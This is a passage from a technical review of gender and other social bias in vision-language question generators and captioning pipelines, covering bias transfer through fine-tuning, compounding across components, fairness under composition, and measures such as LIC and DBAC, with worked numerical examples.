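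The effects of reducing bias before fine-tuning can also survive it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) first trained a hate-speech detector to rely less on words for social groups, then fine-tuned it on new posts without this bias reduction. One measure of false alarms about these groups was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when neither stage included bias reduction. Reducing bias in the final stage instead worked better (4.8). The benefit was smaller when the two stages used posts from different websites. Unlike Steed and colleagues, they reduced bias while training the model on a task very similar to the final one, which may be why more of the effect lasted.

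### Why the results differ

The two CLIP studies are compatible, because they compared different things:

| Study | What the researchers trained after measuring pretraining bias | What they compared | Correlation with downstream bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghate and colleagues | Nothing | Photographs within one group and model | 0.83 on average |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Nothing | Occupations within one model | At least 0.94 for gender |
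| *From Global to Local* | A connector | Ten complete systems | 0.61 at most, not significant |
| Steed and colleagues | The whole model | Occupations within one model | 0.43, mostly due to the fine-tuning data |

Whether the model was trained further seems to matter most. If its parameters stay the same, it can't lose its associations. Further training can remove them, but isn't guaranteed to. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For Mistral and Falcon, the biases of the two versions correlated above 0.98, although the tuned versions were somewhat less biased. Instruction tuning covers many tasks and may include little about which pronoun goes with which occupation.

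The amount of relevant data would explain this and the results for eye bags and toxic comments. Fine-tuning replaces an association when it supplies enough examples that don't fit it; otherwise the model keeps relying on what it learned before. The total size of the dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether a bias survives, because a large dataset may contain very few examples of a particular group in a particular situation.

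The effect of freezing is less clear. Frozen parameters should preserve their bias, but the rest of the system can learn to ignore what they supply. *From Global to Local* found no clear effect from differences between the encoders, even though both large components were frozen. When Jin and colleagues froze their hate-speech and toxicity models after reducing the bias, the final bias was lower in one experiment and higher in two others. They suggest that a frozen model is less flexible and so relies more on simple, misleading clues.

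Some of the disagreement may also come from the measures. *From Global to Local* compared the bias of CLIP models on a full set of photographs with their bias on five subsets, before attaching a language model. For gender, the correlation between bias on the full set and on a subset was 0.59 for photographs with watermarks but −0.01 for sports photographs. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures of guitars. If a model's score depends this much on the photographs, a weak correlation between that score and the bias in its captions of other photographs isn't good evidence that its bias has disappeared. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the same measure before and after prompting.

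### What this means for question generators

Prompting a vision-language model to write questions leaves its parameters unchanged, so its existing associations will probably affect the questions. Better instructions may reduce the bias without changing which groups it affects. In experiments by Sivakumar and colleagues, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher even when the prompt included 20 to 100 examples, some of which contradicted the stereotypes.

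In a two-stage system, pretrained bias can survive fine-tuning in one component but not the other. In *MultiQG-TI*, Wang and Baraniuk (2023) fine-tuned only the model that writes the questions and kept the image-to-text model fixed. If such an image-to-text model tends to call female doctors nurses, it will still do so after fine-tuning. The question writer could learn to rely less on such words. It also receives any text that another model finds in the image, which might include a name badge showing the woman's job.

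The same reasoning applies to adapters, which are small modules added to a pretrained network and trained while most of the network stays frozen. An adapter version of Multi-VQG would keep more of its pretraining than a fully fine-tuned one, so it might also keep more bias. This is untested, and the mixed results for freezing are a reason not to assume it.

Full fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily remove the bias either. Although 4,096 images were enough to overwrite a bias about eye bags, that network was learning a single yes-or-no label. The 31,421 questions that Yeh and colleagues collected for Multi-VQG cover many kinds of events, and few of them may concern, say, a woman in scrubs or an older man with a baby. For common scenes such as weddings, the generator probably learns mostly from the crowd workers' questions, including any stereotypes in them. For rarer scenes, it probably relies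 more on its pretraining.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a generator on the same questions, one starting from the original pretrained model and the other from a less biased version. They would compare the questions each copy generates about men and women, separately for scenes that are common and rare in the fine-tuning data. They would also need to repeat the fine-tuning several times, because a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

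## What happens to bias when components are stacked

Each component in a question generator uses the output of earlier ones, so a bias in one can affect all the later ones. A later component may repeat the bias, add to it or cancel some of it. Researchers often say that biases "compound" when models are combined. The word refers to several effects, some of which can occur even while the difference between questions about women and questions about men gets smaller.

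### When a guess becomes a fact

In a plain two-stage system, the question generator receives only a description of the photograph, so it has to treat any guess in that description as a fact.

The Multi-VQG paper by Yeh and colleagues includes two similar recognition errors, though neither involves social bias. Both systems made their errors on the same five photographs. A crowd worker who saw these photographs had asked how the Red Sox, a baseball team, would do that year. An end-to-end system asked "Are you fascinated by football?", apparently because it mistook the people in the last photograph for football players. A two-stage system asked "Have you ever been to a costume party before?", but the people wearing costumes in one photograph weren't at a costume party.

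Each system made its mistake even though it used image features when writing the question. The examples don't include the intermediate text, so they don't show for certain which component went wrong.

Longer descriptions give a captioner more chances to invent something. Hirota and colleagues flag a GPT-4 Vision caption for mentioning a gender that isn't in the image. A person had captioned the photograph as a girl sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk, but GPT-4 Vision added a man on a couch whose "presence suggests a family setting". A question writer working from that caption could easily ask about the girl's father.

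### A worked example with 100 cooks

Suppose 66 of 100 cooks in a set of photographs are women, but the captioner labels 84 of them as women, as in the 2017 imSitu results. Suppose also that every mistake is a man labeled as a woman. The question writer sees only the label. It asks about home life 40 percent of the time when the label is "woman" and 20 percent of the time when it is "man". (These two rates are invented.)

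| | With correct labels | With the captioner's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Home-life questions per 100 photographs | 33.2 | 36.8 |
| Rate for photographs of women | 40% | 40% |
| Rate for photographs of men | 20% | 30.6% |
| Gap between women and men | 20 points | 9.4 points |
| Men labeled as women | 0 of 34 | 18 of 34 |

The captioner's bias leads to more home-life questions and mislabels more than half the men. But it also cuts the gap between women and men by more than half, because the 18 mislabeled men now get home-life questions as often as women do. In general, the gap is

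$$\text{gap}=(a-b)(1-e_m-e_w)$$

where *a* and *b* are the question writer's rates for the two labels, and *e<sub>m</sub>* and *e<sub>w</sub>* are the shares of men and women whom the captioner mislabels. A captioner that labeled everyone a woman would bring the gap to zero, which would hardly make the system fair.

Whether bias has compounded therefore depends on the measure. If the pronouns followed the labels, an auditor who sorted the questions by "he" and "she" without looking at the photographs would get yet another result, a gap of 20 points in both columns.

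Some kinds of bias multiply when components are stacked. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studied hiring in two steps, an interview and then a job offer. Among qualified candidates, the ratio of two groups' overall offer rates is the ratio of their interview rates times the ratio of their offer rates once interviewed. The same would apply to a system that asks about people's work only when the image description mentions a job. If the captioner mentions women's jobs 80 percent as often as men's, and the question writer asks about the mentioned jobs 80 percent as often for women as for men, women get work questions 64 percent as often as men.

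In the cooking example, the captioner confuses the groups, which makes it harder for the question writer to treat them differently. In the work example, the captioner describes the groups differently without confusing them, so the question writer can add its own bias.

### What gets lost when an image becomes words

A captioner may give "woman" a probability of 0.55 and "man" 0.45, but if it writes "woman", the question generator doesn't receive either probability. The caption may also leave out details that could have corrected the guess. No study here measures this loss of information in question generators. The best evidence comes from speech translation, which has the same two designs. A cascade turns speech into text and then translates the text, while a direct system translates the speech without a transcript.

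Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, compared cascaded and direct speech translation on about 1,000 clips from TED talks for each of two language pairs. The English sentence "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use *nata e cresciuta* for a woman or *nato e cresciuto* for a man. The speaker's voice may offer a clue that the transcript doesn't preserve. The researchers also tested a cascade that received the speaker's correct gender as a label.

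The table covers words that should have been feminine. Each cell gives the percentage the system translated with the correct feminine form, followed by the percentage it put in the masculine. For the rest, the system produced neither form.

| System | Gender only in the voice: Italian | Gender only in the voice: French | Gender stated in the words: Italian | Gender stated in the words: French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
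| Cascade | 15.9 / 34.5 | 20.4 / 37.5 | 48.9 / 15.7 | 56.3 / 15.6 |
| Direct | 26.7 / 27.2 | 25.4 / 29.5 | 40.6 / 20.5 | 45.0 / 20.3 |
| Cascade with gender label | 43.0 / 10.4 | 53.7 / 7.0 | 46.9 / 15.5 | 54.2 / 14.8 |

When only the voice indicated that the speaker was a woman, the cascade used masculine forms about twice as often as feminine ones. The direct system did better, even though it had far less training data. It did worse than the cascade when the words themselves stated the gender, which Bentivogli and colleagues attribute to that shortage of data.

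The gender label helped a lot when speakers talked about themselves, but it slightly lowered accuracy on feminine words when the sentence already stated the gender. In about half of those clips, the speaker was talking about someone of a different gender. A label in an image system could cause similar confusion if a photograph showed several people and it was unclear which of them the label described.

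Keeping more information isn't always desirable, either. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) found that supplying the speaker's gender raised accuracy on gendered words by up to 30 points, but it warns that relying only on the voice can harm some users. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that systems translate gender more accurately when they encode vocal differences, though it doesn't necessarily recommend this. A person's voice or appearance in a photograph may not match their gender identity. For many questions, a captioner would do better to write "person" than to pass on a more accurate guess at gender.

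An early component can also leave someone out altogether. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. Better speech recognition wouldn't help, because the recognizer never receives the rest of the sentence. Similarly, a question generator that receives only text can't produce a question about someone the caption omits.

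Improving a system may also narrow the gap between groups for one characteristic and widen it for another. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared versions of Whisper, a speech recognition model, by dividing the error rate for the worst-served group by the rate for the best-served group. From the smallest version tested to the largest, this ratio fell from 4.04 to 3.13 for ethnicity but rose from 3.23 to 5.34 for accent. The largest version tended to insert extra words when transcribing speakers with Indian accents.

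### When components share a stereotype

An added component can catch earlier mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Suppose two filters each miss 20 percent of stereotyped questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent get past both. If they miss the same questions, 20 percent get past both, and the second filter removes nothing more. A captioner and a question writer both trained on web text are likely to share at least some stereotypes.

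The problem is more obvious when one model does two jobs. Yeh and colleagues built CLIP into some versions of Multi-VQG. They also used it to choose which of five photographs best matched a human-written question, to help test whether one photograph was enough. They didn't use it to judge generated questions, but another developer could, much as DataComp uses CLIP to filter captions. If CLIP places pictures of female doctors too close to "nurse", a system built on it may generate a question about nursing from such a picture, and CLIP may then score that question highly. A different model would be a better judge, although it could share the stereotype if it learned from similar data.

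Hirota and colleagues' comparison of captions shows that the number of components predicts bias poorly. CapsFusion uses BLIP to write a caption and ChatGPT to merge it with the original. FuseCap uses ChatGPT to merge the original caption with the output of several vision models. ShareGPT4V's captions come from GPT-4 Vision alone.

| Captions | Share of objects mentioned | Leakage above human captions | Gender errors |
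|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion | 44.6% | 1.2 | 1.4% |
| FuseCap | 59.4% | 14.3 | 3.2% |
| ShareGPT4V | 61.7% | 17.4 | 2.5% |

The single model had the most leakage, and the two stacks differed widely. Leakage rose with the share of objects that the captions mentioned. That share explained 99 percent of the variation in leakage, but across only four sets of captions, including the human ones. Hirota and colleagues suspect that the language models add their own stereotypes when they enrich the captions. They didn't test this by replacing the language model and keeping the rest of the stack the same.

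### What "compound" means for VL-BERT

The claim that biases compound is in the full title of a study by Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*. They tested VL-BERT, which fills in missing words with the help of an image. They gave it captions such as "The man is drinking ___" and recorded the probability of "beer". The association between an object *E* and a gender *g* is

$$S(E,g)=\ln\frac{P(E\mid g)}{P(E\mid g_N)}$$

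where *g<sub>N</sub>* is a neutral comparison. The bias score is the association with women minus the association with men:

$$B(E)=S(E,\text{woman})-S(E,\text{man})$$

Suppose the probability of "beer" is 0.20 with "man" in the caption, 0.10 with "person" and 0.05 with "woman". The associations are 0.69 for men and −0.69 for women, and the bias score is about −1.39. A negative score means the model links the object more with men than with women.

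Srinivasan and Bisk used this score to examine three sources of bias:

| Source of bias | Where the gender appears | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on images and text | In the caption, with no image | The same caption in BERT, a text-only model |
| The caption | In the caption, with an image | The same image, with "person" in the caption |
| The image | In the image, with "person" in the caption | The same caption, with no image |

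The main case study covered six objects: aprons, suits, purses, briefcases, wine and beer. Each had 12 images, six with women and six with men. VL-BERT's confidence rose for purses and aprons when the image showed a woman, and for briefcases and beer when it showed a man. Gendered words in the caption also made a clear difference for these four objects, while suits and wine showed little difference in either test. In some cases, the model favored the stereotypical object over the one in the picture.

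The two researchers then tested 40 objects without images. They had started with 50 and kept those that most of their ten survey respondents considered stereotypically masculine or feminine. For most of the 40, the direction of VL-BERT's bias matched the stereotype. VL-BERT also linked most of them more strongly with men, or less strongly with women, than BERT did.

However, a shift toward men can weaken a stereotype instead of strengthening it. If purses scored 1.0 in BERT and 0.6 in VL-BERT, the shift would be −0.4, toward men, but the link between purses and women would have weakened. This happened with cats, which VL-BERT linked with women less strongly than BERT did.

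The study therefore supports the claim that biases "compound" only in the sense that one model can have biases from several sources. Srinivasan and Bisk didn't measure the bias of a separate image model or test whether a gendered caption and a gendered image together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. All the results are probabilities of single missing words in captions, and the study used 12 images per object, which is too few to say much about the size of an effect.

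### Guesses about people whose gender isn't visible

An association sometimes weakens as it passes through a model. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four vision-language models on generated images of workers in 15 occupations. The workers were faceless or obscured, and a person checked that nothing visible showed their gender.

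When the prompt was to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. LLaVA was the exception, and described 80 percent of the delivery drivers as male. The results changed when the models had to guess "male" or "female" in one word:

| Occupation | Women among US workers | "Male" guesses across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
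| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

The models did not make most hairdressers and babysitters female, as they would have if they were simply repeating occupational stereotypes. To see what happened inside the models, the researchers examined the vectors for small patches of each image at successive layers. They projected each vector into the space the model uses for text, found the 20 closest words from lists such as "man, father, boy" and "woman, mother, girl", and calculated the balance between male and female words.

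For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the patches were closer to female words in the middle layers, but the association faded in the late layers and sometimes reversed. Male associations, such as those for firefighters, lasted to the end. When the researchers shuffled the gender labels on the words, 98 percent of the signal disappeared, so the measure depends on the words' meanings. Adding a "female" direction to the middle layers changed a "male" guess to "female", but adding a random vector of the same kind did not. This suggests the associations affect the answers, though it doesn't explain why the female ones fade.

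When the input was only the name of an occupation, female associations for nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger in the late layers instead of fading as they did with images. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the associations come from the vision encoder rather than the language model. That goes further than the evidence, because the fading occurs in layers that process both image patches and words. The language model may handle the two kinds of input differently.

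If the same pattern holds for question generators, the two designs could assign different genders to the person in the same photograph. An end-to-end system might generate "What is he doing with the flowers?", while a two-stage system that first generates the caption "a florist arranging flowers" might use "she" instead. Nobody appears to have tested this. The one-word guesses overstate the likely problem, since a generator can usually use "the person" or otherwise avoid mentioning gender.

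### When biases cancel out

Bower and colleagues show how biases in opposite directions can offset each other. In their example, 90 majority-group applicants and 10 equally qualified minority-group applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If minority applicants are three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, they get five of the 20. If those five are a third as likely as the majority interviewees to get an offer, the minority group can expect 0.2 jobs on average, which is 10% of the two jobs and equal to its share of the applicants.

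In *More is Less?*, Drissi (2024) tried to find out how often text and image biases interact in this way. The study sensibly defines amplification as a combined bias larger than both separate biases, mitigation as one smaller than both, and a neutral interaction as one in between. It reports that 22 percent of interactions were amplification, 11 percent were mitigation and 67 percent were neutral.

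These percentages aren't evidence about real models, because Drissi simulated the bias scores with random numbers. The combined score was a weighted mix of the text and image scores plus random noise. If the weights add up to one, the mix always falls between the two scores, so only the noise can produce amplification or mitigation. The counts in the results section (four, one and 13) also don't match the percentages in the abstract.

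*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence, although its systems used only text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a small model called an embedder finds a relevant document, and a language model uses it to answer a question. The test questions, such as "Who is a famous athlete?", could be answered correctly with either a man or a woman. The bias score runs from −1, where every answer is a man, to 1, where every answer is a woman. The original embedder scored −0.25.

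| Language model | Bias alone | Bias with the original embedder | Embedder bias needed for a balanced system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | 0.32 |

Connecting two components that both favored men increased gender bias in two of these systems and slightly reduced it in the third. The combined bias did not equal the sum of the components' biases in any of them. For the smallest model, that sum would have been −0.77. Political bias mostly shrank, going from −0.85 to −0.50 in the smallest model, where negative scores mean a liberal leaning.

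To study the relationship, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned embedders to have different levels of bias and connected them to each language model. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$R=sE+L+\epsilon$$

Here *R* is the bias of the whole system, *E* that of the embedder and *L* that of the language model alone. The sensitivity *s* is how much *R* changes per unit change in *E*, and *ε* covers other effects of adding a document. For the smallest Llama model, the gender sensitivity calculated from the table is about 1, since raising the embedder's bias by 0.63 raised the system's by 0.62. With a neutral embedder, the system's bias would still have been about −0.37, so the embedder had to favor women to balance it.

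An embedder with 109 million parameters could therefore offset the gender bias of a language model with 405 billion. But how much opposite bias the embedder needed depended on the language model and the kind of bias, so replacing either component could make the system biased again.

This approach would be harder to use with photographs. Kim and colleagues could favor women without making the answers wrong, because each question had correct answers of either gender. A captioner that called some male doctors women to offset a question writer's bias would be describing them incorrectly.

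Cancellation can also hide unfair treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model may favor a group because of one feature and penalize it because of another, so that the totals look equal even though individuals face different rules. In a question generator, too many work questions about women in offices could offset too few about women in hospitals, but a photograph of a female doctor could still prompt a question about her children.

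### Fair components can form an unfair system

Even components with no bias to pass on can produce an unfair result together. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this for systems that make yes-or-no decisions. They mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for a given task must have similar chances of each outcome:

$$|p_u-p_v|\le D(u,v)$$

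Here *p<sub>u</sub>* and *p<sub>v</sub>* are two people's chances of a "yes", and *D* is how much the people differ in ways relevant to the task. If they don't differ in those ways, *D* is zero and their chances must be the same.

One of their theorems concerns tasks that compete for a single place, such as two advertisements for one slot on a web page. For any two tasks in which people can differ, there are decision rules that are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete, however the system breaks ties.

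A question generator could have this problem if it shows only one question per photograph. Suppose one component proposes questions about children for 60 percent of photographs of adults with children and 20 percent of other photographs, which seems reasonable. Another component proposes questions about work for 50 percent of photographs of either kind. If the system prefers the question about children whenever it has both, the chance of a work question is

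$$(1-0.6)\times 0.5=0.2\quad\text{with children,}\qquad (1-0.2)\times 0.5=0.4\quad\text{without.}$$

Adults pictured with children now get half as many work questions, although the component that writes those questions treats everyone alike. If the photographs show women with children more often than they show men with children, women will also get fewer work questions.

Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose a task at random before looking at the person, then run only the component for that task. If each task is equally likely to be chosen, both kinds of photograph would get a work question 25 percent of the time. However, more photographs would get no question at all, because the system would no longer try the other component.

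The theorem shows that fair components can form an unfair system, not that they usually do. Dwork and Ilvento also show that seemingly unfair components can be carefully combined into a fair system, so testing components separately can't establish whether the whole system is fair. A later paper, *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), similarly found that when a system first selects a group of people and then scores its members, a selection step that is fair by itself can still skew the final outcome.

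Another of the 2018 theorems applies when a person gets several chances at the same outcome, as when a student applies to several colleges. Even if each college is fair, the chance of getting into at least one may not be. A system that writes several questions about each photograph could have the same problem. Suppose an auditor accepts a difference of 10 points between groups, and each question has a 20 percent chance of making an unsupported guess about a person from one group and a 30 percent chance for a person from another. With three independent questions, the chances of at least one such guess are 49 and 66 percent, a difference of 17 points. With 20 questions, the difference almost disappears, but only because both chances are close to 100 percent.

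## Statistical measures of bias in generated text

Fair components can form an unfair system, so an audit has to examine the generated questions themselves, and enough of them to reveal an imbalance in topics. Most measures that compare whole collections of text were designed for captions, but one was designed for interview questions.

### Leakage in captions, step by step

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed a measure called LIC, short for "leakage for image captioning". It compares the leakage in generated captions with the leakage in human ones:

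1. Label each photograph with the apparent gender of the person in it.
2. Mask the gendered words in both sets of captions, so that "a woman is cooking" becomes "a [gender] is cooking".
3. In the human captions, also mask every word that the captioning model never uses. People have larger vocabularies, and the extra words would give the human captions' classifier more clues.
4. Train one classifier on the human captions and another on the generated ones.
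5. Test each classifier on captions it hasn't seen. A correct guess scores the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess scores zero. Average the scores.
6. Subtract the human score from the generated score.

As a formula, this is

$$\text{LIC}=\text{LIC}_M-\text{LIC}_D,\qquad \text{LIC}_M=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i=a_i]$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the labeled gender for caption *i*, *â<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's guess and *s<sub>i</sub>* is its confidence. The term in brackets counts as 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. LIC<sub>D</sub> is the same average for the human captions. A positive LIC means that the model's captions reveal more about gender than the human captions do.

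The same steps would work for questions if people had also written questions about the same photographs. Here is an invented example with four photographs:

| Person in the photograph | Guess from the human question | Guess from the generated question |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman, 0.6 | Woman, 0.8 |
| Woman | Man, 0.7 | Woman, 0.7 |
| Man | Man, 0.7 | Man, 0.9 |
| Man | Woman, 0.6 | Woman, 0.6 |
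| Average score | (0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.325 | (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.600 |

LIC is 0.275, or 27.5 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. With equal numbers of men and women, a classifier with no useful clues would score 25, because it would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5.

### What LIC found in captioning models

Hirota and colleagues tested nine captioning models on COCO photographs, training each classifier ten times from different starting points. These are four of the results:

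| Captioning model | Human captions | Generated captions | LIC | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 39.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 | 14.3% |
| OSCAR | 39.3 | 48.5 | 9.2 | 1.4% |
| NIC+ | 39.5 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 12.9% |
| NIC+Equalizer | 39.5 | 51.3 | 11.8 | 7.7% |

Equalizer is a training method that makes a captioner rely on the person rather than the background when it chooses a gendered word. It reduced gender errors but increased leakage, because the rest of the caption became more stereotyped. A question generator might similarly get more pronouns right and still ask women and men about different things.

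All nine models had a positive LIC, so Hirota and colleagues conclude that they all amplify gender bias. That conclusion depends partly on the classifier. When they used a fine-tuned BERT model to process the captions, LIC fell to −0.8 for NIC and 0.3 for another model. The result for Equalizer is more reliable, since Equalizer had the highest LIC with all three classifiers they tried. For skin tone, LIC ranged from 4.5 to 8.6, but the test set had only 220 images.

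Hirota and colleagues also hid parts of the photographs to find the source of the leakage. With both the person and the most gender-linked object hidden, OSCAR's captions still scored 39.0. They attribute much of this to the language part of the captioner. However, the rest of the photograph can also reveal gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on COCO photographs with the people covered by rectangles. Given one photograph of a woman and one of a man, it would rank them correctly 70.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

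A related measure adjusts for accuracy instead of vocabulary. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) adds random errors to the correct labels until they are as inaccurate as the model's predictions, then compares how much each leaks. The method works for image labels but would be hard to apply to questions, which have no single correct version.

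The closest test on real questions is in *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews*, where a classifier guessed a candidate's gender somewhat better than chance. The researchers selected equal numbers of questions put to men and women from each topic, so differences in topic frequency can't explain the result. But they don't report masking gendered words, so words such as "girl" may explain some of it.

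### Which way the influence runs

A high LIC doesn't show how gender became linked to the rest of the text. A question generator might write "she" because the photograph shows a kitchen, or ask about cooking because the photograph shows a woman. Replacing "she" with "the person" would fix the first problem but not the second.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, developed a measure that separates the two for image labels. They started from the 2017 mean amplification formula, which measures only how often a model predicts two labels together. By that formula, the share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70 percent in the training data to 83 percent in the predictions. But the model found keyboards less often than it should have in photographs of men, and the share rose because it predicted "man" too often when there was a keyboard.

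Their measure is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\sigma_{at}\,\Delta_{at}$$

where |*A*| is the number of groups and |*T*| the number of activities or objects. The sign *σ* is +1 if group *a* and activity *t* occur together more often in the training data than their separate frequencies would predict, and −1 otherwise. The change Δ depends on the direction:

$$\Delta_{at}=\begin{cases}P(\hat t\mid a)-P(t\mid a)&\text{group influences activity}\\[2pt]P(\hat a\mid t)-P(a\mid t)&\text{activity influences group}\end{cases}$$

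The hats mark predictions. Suppose people ask about family in 20 percent of their questions about women and 10 percent of their questions about men, while a generator does so in 30 percent and 5 percent. Women contribute +0.10. For men, the change is −0.05 and the sign is −1, so they contribute +0.05. The average is 0.075, so the group influences the topic more in the generated questions than in the human ones.

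The sign also corrects for unequal numbers of men and women. In COCO, men appear in about 70 percent of all the photographs but only 56 percent of those with ovens, so ovens are linked with women. The 2017 formula links ovens with men because 56 percent is more than half.

Wang and Russakovsky tested the measure by training models on photographs with the people increasingly hidden. The influence of gender on objects fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, and the influence of objects on gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, as one would expect if models infer gender from the surroundings when the person is hidden. They also found captions in which Equalizer corrected the gender but added a stereotype. For one photograph, the original model's caption described a man in front of a market selling bananas. Equalizer's caption correctly described a woman, but in a red dress with an umbrella.

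Small technical choices can change bias scores. The 2017 model predicted "man" for 75.6 percent of the photographs, although only 71.2 percent showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the model's cutoff so that the two shares matched, the 2017 measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Bias scores also vary between equally accurate training runs, yet 25 of the 48 fairness papers Wang and Russakovsky surveyed gave no error bars.

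Bias in generated questions is also hard to measure because there is no correct share of questions about family. Wang and Russakovsky faced the same problem when they had a BERT model choose pronouns for occupations. They compared the same set of choices with three baselines, and the influence of occupation on gender was 0.137 with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 with Wikipedia, and −0.125 with US employment figures. Using human-written questions as the baseline would hide any bias that the generator copied from them.

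Comparing more than two stages can help show where a bias enters. In a study of captions, Wang and colleagues compared human labels, the vision model's labels, human captions and generated captions. If a harm appears in the generated captions but not in the vision model's labels, it must have come from the language model or the human captions used in training. An auditor could also compare a two-stage system's questions with the descriptions it generated first.

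### DBAC, a directional measure for captions

In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) combined leakage with direction in a measure called DBAC ("directional bias amplification in captioning"). They object that LIC can't show the direction of a bias, that its scores depend on the text encoder (the part of the classifier that turns a caption into numbers), and that it masks words the captioner never uses. If "tire" and "diaper" are both masked, "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" become identical, and a strong clue about gender is lost. DBAC replaces each such word with the closest one the captioner does use, such as "wheel" for "tire".

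To measure the influence of gender on objects, they mask the gendered words and train classifiers to guess gender, as in LIC. They then weight each classifier's accuracy *Q*:

$$\omega=Q\cdot\frac{P(t)}{P(a)},\qquad \text{DBAC}=\frac{\omega_M-\omega_H}{\omega_M+\omega_H}$$

Here *P*(*t*) is how often the captions mention an object, *P*(*a*) is how common the gender is in the photographs, and *M* and *H* stand for model and human captions. The weight comes from Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of a gender given a caption into the probability of a caption given a gender. Calculating the probability of a whole caption is impractical, so Nair and colleagues use the frequency of the object instead. For the opposite direction, they mask the objects and have the classifiers guess them.

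One experiment tested whether the measures detect gender differences in wording. It used human captions selected so that men and women appeared equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs. In the mildest version, 30 of 50 men with beds were lying and 20 were sitting, and the numbers were reversed for women. In the strongest version, the split was 45 to 5. Measures that count only genders and objects showed no bias in any version. The classifier accuracy used in DBAC rose steadily from 0.64 to 0.89. LIC's score for human captions also detected the bias but didn't rise consistently as the bias grew, going from 0.65 to 0.60, 0.60 and 0.72.

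In another experiment, they hid more and more of the people in the photographs and had BLIP write new captions. This should increase the influence of objects on gender:

| What the team hid | LIC | DBAC, objects influencing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Part of the person | 9.0 | 17.3 |
| The whole person | 10.8 | 28.8 |
| A rectangle around the person | 0.1 | 33.4 |

DBAC follows the change and LIC doesn't, although LIC was not designed to isolate this direction. DBAC scores also varied much less than LIC scores between text encoders. With encoders trained from scratch, the variation relative to the average was 84.5 percent lower for gender. Some of this difference may come from dividing by the average, which makes the variation look very large for any captioner whose average LIC is close to zero.

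When Nair and colleagues applied DBAC to 13 captioning models, objects influenced gender more in the captions from eight models than in human captions. But gender influenced objects less for all 13, which seems to conflict with the LIC results. The weighting could be one reason. Suppose a classifier guesses gender correctly from 60 percent of human captions and 75 percent of generated ones, but the generated captions mention the object half as often. DBAC would be −0.23, which suggests less bias, even though gender is easier to guess. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can make the score too high or too low. This would matter more for questions, which are usually short and may not mention any object.

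### Measuring how game-related a question is

The tennis study by Fu and colleagues measures one difference, chosen in advance, in how closely journalists' questions resemble match commentary. They trained a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, on live commentary from 1,981 men's matches and 1,981 women's matches. The more a question resembles commentary, the lower its perplexity under this model. "The tiebreak, was that the key to the match?" has low perplexity, while "Who designed your clothes today?" has high perplexity.

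The questions came from 6,467 post-match interviews with 167 women and 191 men between 2000 and 2015. Average perplexity was higher for women (*p* < 0.001). In a sample this large, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so the controls are more informative:

| Possible explanation | How Fu and colleagues checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few famous players | Averaged by player, for those with at least ten questions | The difference remained (*p* < 0.05) |
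| A few eccentric questions | Separated questions with common and uncommon words | Both kinds differed, uncommon ones more |
| Differences in ranking | Separated top-ten players from the rest | Both groups differed |
| Winning or losing | Separated wins from losses | The difference was similar after both |

In a comparison of the same players at different points in their careers, women were asked questions that were less related to the game when they were ranked outside the top ten than when they were ranked in it. The questions men were asked did not change significantly.

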